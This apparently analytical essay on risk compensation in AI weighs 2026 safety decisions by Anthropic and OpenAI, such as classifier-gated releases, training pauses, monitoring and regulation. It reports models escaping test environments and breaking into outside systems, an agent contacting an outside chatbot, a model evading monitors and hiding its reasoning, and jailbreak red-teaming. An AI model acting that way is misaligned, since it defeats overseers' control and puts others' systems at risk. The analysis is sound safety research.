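The best evidence for risk compensation in AI so far is Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5. In April 2026 the company limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to offer the same level of capability to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and described the new safeguards as "robust enough for a general release".

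The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the other sessions, Fable 5 performs practically as well as Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners.

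Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. Another partner sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some of them disguised with 30 publicly known techniques, and it complied with none. Real attackers can make many attempts and learn from each refusal, so this result is only limited evidence that the safeguards would stop them. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible.

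If the safeguards had failed these tests, Anthropic would most likely have kept the model restricted for longer. It had stated this condition two months earlier, before it knew whether it could meet it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, knowing this would frustrate customers, so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

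According to the same account, however, Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch and doubled the number of people working on these safeguards. A company does that when it has already decided it wants to release something. The plan to release probably came first and led to the safeguards, as with the men who started PrEP because they were already taking risks. Anthropic may have decided to launch for commercial reasons and then set the date according to how good the safeguards were.

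Anthropic also charged less than half as much for Fable 5 as for Mythos Preview: $10 per million tokens (pieces of text) that a customer sends and $50 per million that the model writes. Lower prices increase use, as wider access does. But Mythos 5 costs the same as Fable 5 and lacks its safeguards against hacking, so those safeguards can't explain the price cut. Computing capacity also limited use. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until the company had more capacity. Attributing all the growth in use after June to the safeguards would therefore overestimate the response to them.

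### Risks that the classifiers don't cover

The offset ratio for public misuse of Fable 5 is undefined, because the public had no access to a model of this class before June and so could not misuse one. The release resembles the step into the dangerous valley, or past it. What matters is whether the remaining risk is small enough for society to accept. The risk from hacking may well be small enough, if the classifiers work as well in practice as they did in tests.

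The case is weaker for other risks. Anthropic found in tests that Mythos 5 showed misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, about as rarely as Opus 4.8 did, and expected the same of Fable 5. But Fable 5 can work unsupervised for longer than any earlier Claude model. If more people give it longer jobs, there will be more incidents of this kind, even if the classifiers stop every hacker. Similarly, PrEP protects its users against HIV but not syphilis.

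Biology is where the next response could come. Fable 5 sends most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model, because Anthropic preferred blocking too much to delaying the release. It wants to narrow the block as soon as it can. A better classifier would give it a choice, as these invented figures for a million biology requests, 1,000 of them harmful, illustrate:

| Classifier and setting | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
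| --- | --- | --- |
| Present classifier | 80% | 10 |
| Better classifier, just as strict | 80% | 2 |
| Better classifier, less strict | 20% | 10 |

With the less strict setting, the better classifier lets through as many harmful requests as the old one did, so the offset ratio is 100%. This setting is still probably the right choice if those ten requests do little damage, because the stronger model now answers four times as many harmless requests. Anthropic could make this trade without announcing a release, so outsiders would notice only if the company published both rates.

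### Suspension and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

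The government decided to suspend Fable 5, so the suspension doesn't show whether Anthropic would have pulled back on its own after learning that a safeguard was weaker than it thought. Anthropic considered the problem minor and might have fixed it without taking the model offline. It did choose to train a stricter classifier, even though this one interrupts ordinary programming work more often. When the model returned to the public, it was no less restricted than before.

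The episode also suggests that growth in exposure is less automatic than it seemed. An outside authority that can remove a model from the market within a day can cap g, whatever the developer wants. In this case the method was crude, since it also cut off people using the model to defend their systems.

### Harm and benefit since June

Most of the measured benefits of these models come from organisations that had early or restricted access. Anthropic reports that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to change a program of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. Its own scientists used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and nine of the 14 proteins they studied yielded strong candidates. Selected customers and the company's own staff could have had these results without a general release, so the benefit to weigh against the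 added risk is what everyone else gained.

There is less evidence about harm. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but by then the public had been able to use it for only about three days. The serious incidents that became known later in the summer happened inside the companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after someone accidentally connected them to the internet. Classifiers that screen customers' requests do not prevent such incidents.

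A much better measure would be the total number of successful misuses, which is the rate per session multiplied by the number of sessions. Anthropic could estimate this because it now keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days to look for complex attacks. If it published monthly estimates, researchers could see whether use was growing faster than safeguards were reducing the rate of misuse.

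### Anthropic's promise to pause

Some critics might take another of Anthropic's 2026 decisions as evidence of risk compensation. When Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it acknowledged that the policy implied a pause in training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that implied commitment.

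Anthropic (2026) argued that the safeguards it expected to need at the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. If success had made the company complacent, we would expect it to have argued that its safeguards were now good enough. Anthropic cited a RAND report, according to which protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. It also said that governments had done less than it had hoped. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead.

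The remaining reason was that evaluation results were much less clear than Anthropic had expected when it wrote the policy. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end.

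The company handled this uncertainty differently at different safeguard levels. When it couldn't tell whether a model needed the third level, which mainly guards against chemical and biological weapons, it applied those safeguards anyway. It introduced them in May 2025 and found the burden reasonable. At higher levels, where caution could have meant stopping, it treated the same uncertainty as a reason to weaken its promise. The burden of caution seems to explain this difference better than confidence in the safeguards does.

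Anthropic's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the most obvious hidden motive is a wish to keep up with rivals, which would be a response to competition rather than to safer models. Anthropic also kept the safeguards that had worked. It promised public but non-binding safety goals, a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, outside review of those reports. Under the new version, according to Time, Anthropic will also delay development if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

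In August, however, Axios reported that Anthropic had called a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. This is risk compensation if the safeguards were the reason Anthropic kept training, as its argument implies. But by then it had no commitment to pause and several commercial reasons not to, so it may have continued without them. In that case, the safeguards changed its justification but not its decision, and society kept their full benefit.

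### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work by the time Anthropic made this argument. In July, during a test of hacking ability, its models had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately halted research jobs in which its strongest models could run code or use tools with possible internet access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, an unreleased model, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

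OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

The pause resembled a commitment in OpenAI's framework, quoted in an earlier Fortune article (2026), to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Safety experts said in July that the escape might mean OpenAI had already crossed the Critical threshold. The pause was only partial, since smaller training runs continued under stricter controls. But OpenAI kept its largest run on hold while its main rival publicly declined to pause.

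OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Several leaders of safety work had left, and one outside expert told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another escape would have been bad publicity. A shortage of computing power is a less likely explanation. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra forced the company to stop new sign-ups for its $200 subscription, but only in September, after the first pause.

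The second pause began with a smaller incident. On 20 September, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's own account, says that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. The job still ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI's August procedure required them to pause after 30 minutes unless they could show the alarm was false.

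OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In this case, a safety advance led to more caution. OpenAI had greatly expanded its monitoring in August, and without that expansion it might have discovered the connection much later or not at all. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of the improved environment and fixed the flaws they found before training resumed.

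The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. At the pace in Gan's scenario, a company's computing power grows by about 10% in that time. If better containment halved the hazard but also persuaded OpenAI that it would never need such pauses again, the offset ratio would be 10% on this rough measure of lost capability. This leaves out the longer delay to the largest run, but only a far longer pause would cancel the benefit of halving the hazard.

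The new monitoring also slows OpenAI down a little, because it uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. About a sixth of the combined computing power now goes to monitoring, so if computing power limits the company, exposure shrinks unless OpenAI buys more chips.

### Better safeguards and the release of Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than a month after slowing it down. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and said its safeguards now reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI thus repeated the pattern of Fable 5, a rival's model, within three months, and it too had written down its condition for release beforehand.

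In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 59%. The share that succeeded fell from 41% to 8.5%, a reduction of 79%. Total harm would return to its earlier level if people made nearly five times as many attempts, or if they made the same number and each success did about five times as much damage. The second possibility is plausible because Astra is much better than Sol at turning software flaws into working attacks.

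Repeated attempts also help an attacker. If each of ten attempts had an independent chance of success, at least one would succeed against Sol 99.5% of the time and against Astra 59% of the time. That is a reduction of only 41%, which a 70% increase in the number of attackers would cancel. OpenAI has other layers of protection, including programs that look for suspicious accounts, so the true reduction could be much larger. But a decision-maker who looks only at single requests could easily overestimate f.

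Astra also misbehaved less than Sol in tests. When OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, Sol tried it in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol.

Monitoring had become a weaker protection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could also sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to. This makes the drop in flags harder to interpret. If monitors caught 80% of serious misbehaviour by Sol but only 40% by Astra, flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. The cheating test is less affected by this problem because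 it counted what the models tried to do.

OpenAI disclosed the weakness on the day of the release, so its leaders evidently knew about it and went ahead. They may have been right that the better behaviour mattered more than the added difficulty of monitoring. It would be more worrying if they later reduced other precautions because flags had become rare.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* would have required the company to wait if the safeguards had fallen short. The rule makes a delay likely but doesn't guarantee one, because the company's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee.

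### Safety cases and the clause on rivals

After the second incident, OpenAI began to ask for more evidence before training as well as before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposed that developers be required to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Safety cases, which are used in aviation and nuclear power, are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI describes them as something to build towards and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

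OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes how the company now trains models without internet access and reviews their safety at each stage. A model must pass one review before employees can use it in their daily work and another before the public can use it. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop the training or withhold the release. A central system can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function, according to 日本時事新聞.

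These improvements are large, and outsiders should watch for risk compensation. A company that can stop a model in 35 seconds may feel freer to give its agents more tools or to run more of them at once. So far OpenAI has instead added a restriction by cutting its training off from the internet. The improvements may also be less complete than the company believes. BNN Bloomberg reports that in a review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes.

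OpenAI's restraint also depends on its competitors. Since April 2025 the framework has said that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) quotes a critic who was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework but saw the new version as a quiet reduction in commitments.

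The clause would let OpenAI lower its standards in response to a rival's carelessness, whereas risk compensation would mean lowering them in response to an improvement in safety. A safety advance could even protect those standards. If a good safeguard is cheap and OpenAI's rivals adopt it, none of them releases an unprotected system, so OpenAI has no grounds to invoke the clause. This would not work with a safeguard that only OpenAI could afford.

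OpenAI paused in 2026 even though Anthropic didn't, so the pressure from rivals was not overwhelming. But OpenAI has made clear that it doesn't want to pause alone too often. Siddiqui reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a joint voluntary pause with competitors at a staff meeting in September. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide safety standards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the argument that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, and notes that OpenAI believes this happened when it paused.

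### How far these cases identify a cause

The releases of Fable 5 and Astra are fairly strong evidence that safeguards can determine when the public gets a powerful model. Both developers stated their condition for release in advance, waited until they judged that they had met it, and released soon afterwards. The evidence would be much weaker if they had only explained their decisions afterwards, because companies prefer to credit their safeguards rather than their sales targets.

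Still, two releases can't establish how large the effect usually is. A company holding back a finished model has more restraint to give up than most, and such cases attract the most attention. When a developer improves a filter on a model that everyone can already use, the developer's behavior may not change, and nobody writes about it. Looking only at famous releases therefore exaggerates the response. Unannounced changes can lead to the opposite error, since a developer has little reason to disclose that it has cut back its testing or loosened a classifier.

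Timing doesn't separate the explanations very well either. Throughout 2026 models were becoming stronger, rivals were catching up, and both companies were preparing to sell shares, all of which would push them towards earlier releases. In August OpenAI paused, while the other company, which trusted its safeguards more, did not. Trust in safeguards may not explain the difference, because only OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment and only OpenAI had a framework that required it to stop.

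Comparisons within a single model are more promising. Fable 5 has the same rivals, price and computing supply whether a customer asks about biology or accounting, yet Anthropic allowed very different levels of access to the two subjects. If Anthropic later improves the biology classifier and promptly allows more biology requests, but leaves access to hacking abilities unchanged, general competitive pressure would be a poor explanation for the change.

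Developers could make such comparisons much easier to interpret by recording, before testing a safeguard, what they will do if it passes and if it fails. If a company plans to release in June either way, the release is not risk compensation, because it does not depend on the safeguard passing.

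## Whether governments relaxed other precautions

Developers control only some of the precautions against AI accidents and misuse. Governments can also license models, inspect companies, make them pay for damage and prepare for emergencies. If visible progress on safety persuades officials or voters that these measures are less necessary, the public can lose part of the benefit of that progress even when developers keep all their own precautions.

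Governments loosen rules for many reasons, so a looser rule is by itself weak evidence of risk compensation. If safer models had made officials overconfident, we would expect them to cite that safety as a reason, relax the rules for the risks that safeguards had reduced most, and tighten them again after a public failure. We would also expect voters to worry less. In 2025 and 2026, officials mostly gave other reasons, and voters stayed worried.

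### How a society could be lulled

Guest and colleagues describe a technique that cuts the risk from today's models to almost nothing but fails on more capable ones. People might conclude that AI in general is safe when the risk is only temporarily low, and governments might not pass the laws needed for later models.

This is why they see a possible benefit in the Bing chatbot's bad behaviour in 2023. When it threatened some users, many people learned about misalignment with little harm done.

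This argument holds only if people would not have learned the same lesson in a less harmful way. A company can publish a fault it finds in testing, as Google did with the training run in which a model stopped mentioning its shortcuts. But far fewer people read a safety report than hear about a chatbot that threatens its users, so the Bing episode probably reached people a report would have missed.

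Progress on one risk can also make people confident about another. Guest and colleagues imagine a model that refuses to explain how to use viruses as weapons but still gives advice about other pathogens. An official who hears only about the refusals may think the whole problem is solved.

Some developers may encourage such mistakes. Guest and colleagues use "safety-washing" for work that a developer does more to look safe than to reduce risk. Safety-washing can be cheaper than real safety work, and it may improve a company's reputation and help it avoid regulation or boycotts. Outsiders can't easily tell it from useful safety work, which makes it harder to reward the developers who do useful work.

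In 2026, however, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that some leaders of companies building the strongest models were publicly calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Such calls would be unlikely to make anyone complacent, though a company that wants regulation in general can still fight a particular bill.

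A safety advance can also weaken a legal barrier without misleading anybody. When Guest and colleagues were writing, several jurisdictions were considering rules that would require AI systems to explain certain decisions. Better interpretability research could help more systems meet such rules. Exposure to AI systems would then rise even though the law had not changed, which is harmless only if the explanations are accurate.

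### Why the EU delayed its rules

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Many of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. That July, the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and set August 2028 as the date for systems built into products such as lifts. The amendment also stopped requiring companies to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. Companies now only have to take measures that support their staff in learning about it.

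European Union lawmakers justified *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in its preamble by citing missing technical standards and the late creation of national authorities, which threatened to make compliance much more expensive. They did not argue that high-risk systems had become safer.

The standards bodies missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025 and its second of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By that month they had published only one standard, on quality management.

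Officials also openly cited a commercial motive. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the amendment as part of an agenda to make Europe more competitive. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister, welcomed it for the same reason, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

Critics told Reuters, in *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026), that Europe was giving in to big technology companies. Raposo (2026), by contrast, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act regulates too much and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". Both complaints are about the burden on business and who should bear it, and neither includes a claim that officials thought AI had become safe.

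Overconfidence in safeguards also does not explain well which rules lawmakers delayed. The safeguards that developers advertised most in 2026 protect general-purpose models such as Fable 5. If those safeguards had reassured lawmakers, the duties on such models would have been obvious ones to delay. But the EU AI Act amendment did not suspend or defer them, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* by the law firm Steptoe.

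Lawmakers tightened the Act where harm was already visible. From December 2026 it bans AI systems that make images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must match the state of the art, so the legal minimum becomes stricter as filters improve.

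This supports the view behind the Bing example, that public failures lead to action. But these images have identifiable victims who can complain to legislators, while a catastrophe that has not happened yet has no victims.

The delay could still increase exposure. If a provider puts one unit of a system on the market before the duties start, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. Providers of stand-alone systems now have 16 more months to qualify for this exemption. If many of them hurry to release systems in that time, risk will rise because of the deadline, not because of better safeguards.

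### American policy and the lead over China

The federal government turned against AI regulation well before the safeguards of 2026 existed. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* traces a series of presidential actions back to January 2025, including a December 2025 order on overriding state AI laws. Those actions cannot have been a response to the classifiers on Fable 5 or the tests of Astra, though older safeguards could have played some part.

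President Trump then added a modest precaution in his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, but the order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence.

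The order refers to "new national security considerations" that come with advanced AI, so officials were reacting to more dangerous models rather than relaxing precautions because models seemed safer. Anthropic reports that it worked closely with several parts of the government as they developed this approach.

Officials weakened the precaution before Trump signed it, but again for reasons other than trust in the safeguards. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks urged it to. Trump said he didn't want a regulatory "blocker" to threaten the American lead over China. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days of early access. The final text was otherwise nearly identical to a leaked version of the draft, according to Pompilio (2026), in *White House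 Releases Executive Order on AI*.

Better safeguards could still lead a government to permit more risk. Guest and colleagues note that the dangerous valley also exists for regulators. A government that greatly values its lead over a rival and gives little weight to harm abroad will approve some systems that are bad for the world as a whole, even if it judges their safety correctly. The closest case so far is the lifting of export controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, but this only reversed a restriction less than three weeks old.

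Two drafts in Congress would trade one precaution for another more directly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. The same draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models.

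Replacing state laws with audits could make the country less safe if the audits missed dangers that a state law would have prevented. But a power to block dangerous models might do more for safety than the state laws it replaced. Confidence in audits probably didn't create the wish to override the states, since Trump had already signed his order on the subject six months before the House draft. The audits look more like a concession to people who worried about losing the state laws.

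### Laws that grew out of developers' policies

Developers' own safety work has sometimes led to more regulation. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one in 2023. It also says the principles behind these frameworks helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Governments thus began to require frontier developers to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

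Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but the resemblance is clear. A working framework shows legislators that a rule is feasible, and a company that already follows such a framework has less reason to oppose a law requiring one.

The frameworks may also have displaced stricter rules. Without them, legislators might have required licences or passed nothing, and there is no way to observe which. A law that mainly requires a company to publish a framework leaves much of the content to the company. In 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause training. A publication requirement could make that change public but not prevent it. The laws therefore add most where they require more than developers were already willing to promise.

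Anthropic expected that when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, the test results would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But the results were unclear, which led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause and gave others little reason to act. Anthropic also blames a political shift towards competitiveness and economic growth.

An official who would rather not regulate can treat an unclear result as a reason to wait. This differs from a false sense of security, because nobody had shown that the models were safe.

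### Testing as a way to speed up adoption

Some governments support AI safety partly because they want people to use more AI. One stated aim of the EU's AI Act is to promote the "uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI". The 2026 amendment gives small companies priority in a planned EU regulatory sandbox, where they can develop and test systems under supervision. The American order similarly calls for rapid deployment of the "best and most secure technology".

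Extra use adds risk whether or not a government intended it, so it belongs in the offset ratio, but it may not be a policy failure. If testing leads to changes that halve the harm per use, and use then doubles, total harm is unchanged and the offset ratio is 100%, yet people may get twice the benefit. That is a success if the government wanted this outcome, but not if it promised to halve total harm. To make the difference clear, officials could publish a forecast of growth in use before a scheme starts, then count only growth beyond the forecast as an unplanned offset.

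Wider use is easiest to defend if testing separates good systems from bad ones. Suppose half of all diagnostic tools make one serious error per 1,000 patients and the other half make nine. Hospitals that can't tell them apart average five. A certificate that only the better tools can earn would lower this to one, and use could grow fivefold before total errors returned to their old level. If every tool earns the certificate, the rate stays at five and total errors rise with use.

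It also matters who bears the remaining risk. A patient who accepts a small chance of a wrong diagnosis can also benefit from a better one, but people who die in a pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help may never have used the model. The argument that safety advances are meant to allow more use is therefore a much better defence for accepting the risk of ordinary errors than for accepting the risk of catastrophic misuse.

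Some extra use makes other people safer. The American order calls for officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including access to the strongest models where appropriate. If a hospital uses such a model to find and fix flaws in its software, criminals have fewer ways in. Assuming this use is as dangerous as any other would overstate the offset.

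### Whether the public feels safer

An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 gives little sign that Americans have become complacent about AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports similar support for protecting workers. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China, the reason Trump had given for resisting a slowdown.

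Other surveys found similar views. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026) cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Public Citizen campaigns for regulation and chose which polls to include, but the independent surveys had broadly similar results.

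Opinion also seems to have changed little during 2026, even though Anthropic and OpenAI released models with much stronger safeguards. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. The "about right" share was eight points higher in the October poll, but this doesn't show that people had relaxed. If everyone who was unsure in February had chosen "about right" or "too slow", those two answers would have totalled 37%, compared with 35% in October.

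The polls cannot show what people would have thought without the safeguards. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July, and many people worry about AI mainly because of their jobs, so other fears could have hidden any reassurance about safety. But most voters have probably never heard of a classifier, so the new safeguards could hardly have reassured them.

Still, public complacency can't explain the looser rules. Governments in Europe and the United States put competitiveness first while most Americans, at least, wanted more regulation. To test whether safety news reassures people, researchers could borrow the design of the geoengineering experiments. They would have a random half of survey participants read about a real safeguard, then ask all participants how strictly the government should regulate AI. A second version could also describe the safeguard's known failures, to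 test whether disclosing them prevents any drop in support for regulation.

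## Estimating the offset for a particular safety advance

Someone deciding whether to fund or approve a particular safeguard needs at least a rough figure for the offset, and no general figure exists. Studies of other industries found everything from almost no offset to more than 100%. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* argues that researchers can learn the true figure only after a measure is in use, but that past cases show patterns clear enough to guide a forecast. A forecast takes seven steps:

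1. Name the advance, the harm it should reduce and the people who will decide how to respond.
2. Describe what would happen without it.
3. Estimate the share of harm per use that it removes (f).
4. Estimate how many times larger exposure becomes because of it (g).
5. Find the most similar cases from other industries.
6. Adjust for the ways in which this case differs from them.
7. Calculate the offset for low, middle and high values of f and g.

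### The world without the advance

An estimate needs a specific description of the advance, such as "a filter against hacking requests, on a model that anyone can already use, over the next year" rather than "a better filter." It also needs a unit of harm, such as deaths or dollars per year. Laws in California and New York already use similar units, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

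The second step is usually harder. The road safety researcher Elvik lists it first among the problems in analysing safety measures. For AI, the answer depends partly on what people can already do with other tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk that an open release adds beyond what existing alternatives pose.

Anthropic made this kind of comparison after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Several weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one working attack. Blocking that workaround prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

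This baseline rises with every release, which can hide a large increase in total risk. If each of ten models adds 10% to the risk from the one before, every step looks small, but the risk grows to 2.6 times its original level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against relying on such comparisons for this reason. An estimator can avoid the problem by also using a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, starts from the risk without any language models, using historical rates and incident reports.

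Experts have to supply many of the remaining numbers, and they may approve what they are shown without scrutiny. The same methodology includes a check for this. Its researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, along with the reasons given for those three.

### Harm per use

Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from misuse as

attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

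The first term is exposure, and the product of the other two is harm per use. A safeguard lowers harm per use if it makes attempts fail more often or makes successful ones less damaging.

A test of one kind of attack can greatly overstate f. Suppose a criminal can break into a company through a deceptive email or a software flaw, and each route independently works 30% of the time. If he tries both, at least one works 51% of the time. A safeguard that completely closes the software route would get a perfect score in a test of that route, but it would only cut his overall success rate from 51% to 30%, which removes 41% of the harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) accounts for differences between attacks by modelling nine scenarios separately, from phishing to espionage.

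An old estimate of f may not hold for a new version of the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* tells developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release. The form of release matters especially, because anyone who can download a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

### Exposure

The number of users can be a poor measure of exposure to misuse. Suppose one in 100,000 users at carefully chosen organisations would misuse a model, compared with one in 1,000 members of the public. A general release that multiplies the number of users by 1,000 would then multiply the number of would-be attackers by about 100,000.

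Anterola and colleagues score each form of release by its exposure relative to public access through the developer's servers, which scores 1. Restricted access scores less, and a model that anyone can download can score more. If restricted access scored 0.01, opening the model to the public would make g equal 100. But they chose their scores as illustrations, and they say the evidence on forms of release is the weakest part of their model. They found too little evidence to set any numerical threshold for biological weapons. Even a careful estimate of g for a new release may therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

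A safeguard also usually comes with other changes. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) separates the response to better efficiency from the response to everything else that changes with it. It describes a Mexican programme that helped people replace old appliances with efficient ones. Electricity use fell by only 7% after people replaced a refrigerator, and it rose after they replaced an air conditioner. The new machines may have been larger or quieter, so the results don't show how people respond to efficiency alone.

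Fable 5 similarly combined new safeguards with a much lower price than Mythos Preview's. Someone deciding whether to fund research on classifiers needs an estimate of the response to the safeguards alone, while a regulator deciding whether to allow the release needs one for the safeguards and the lower price together.

### Comparisons and adjustments

Hedlund's conditions help to pick comparable cases. Vrolix lists six factors that Elvik proposed in 2004, two of which largely match Hedlund's. According to the other four, people adapt more to a measure if:

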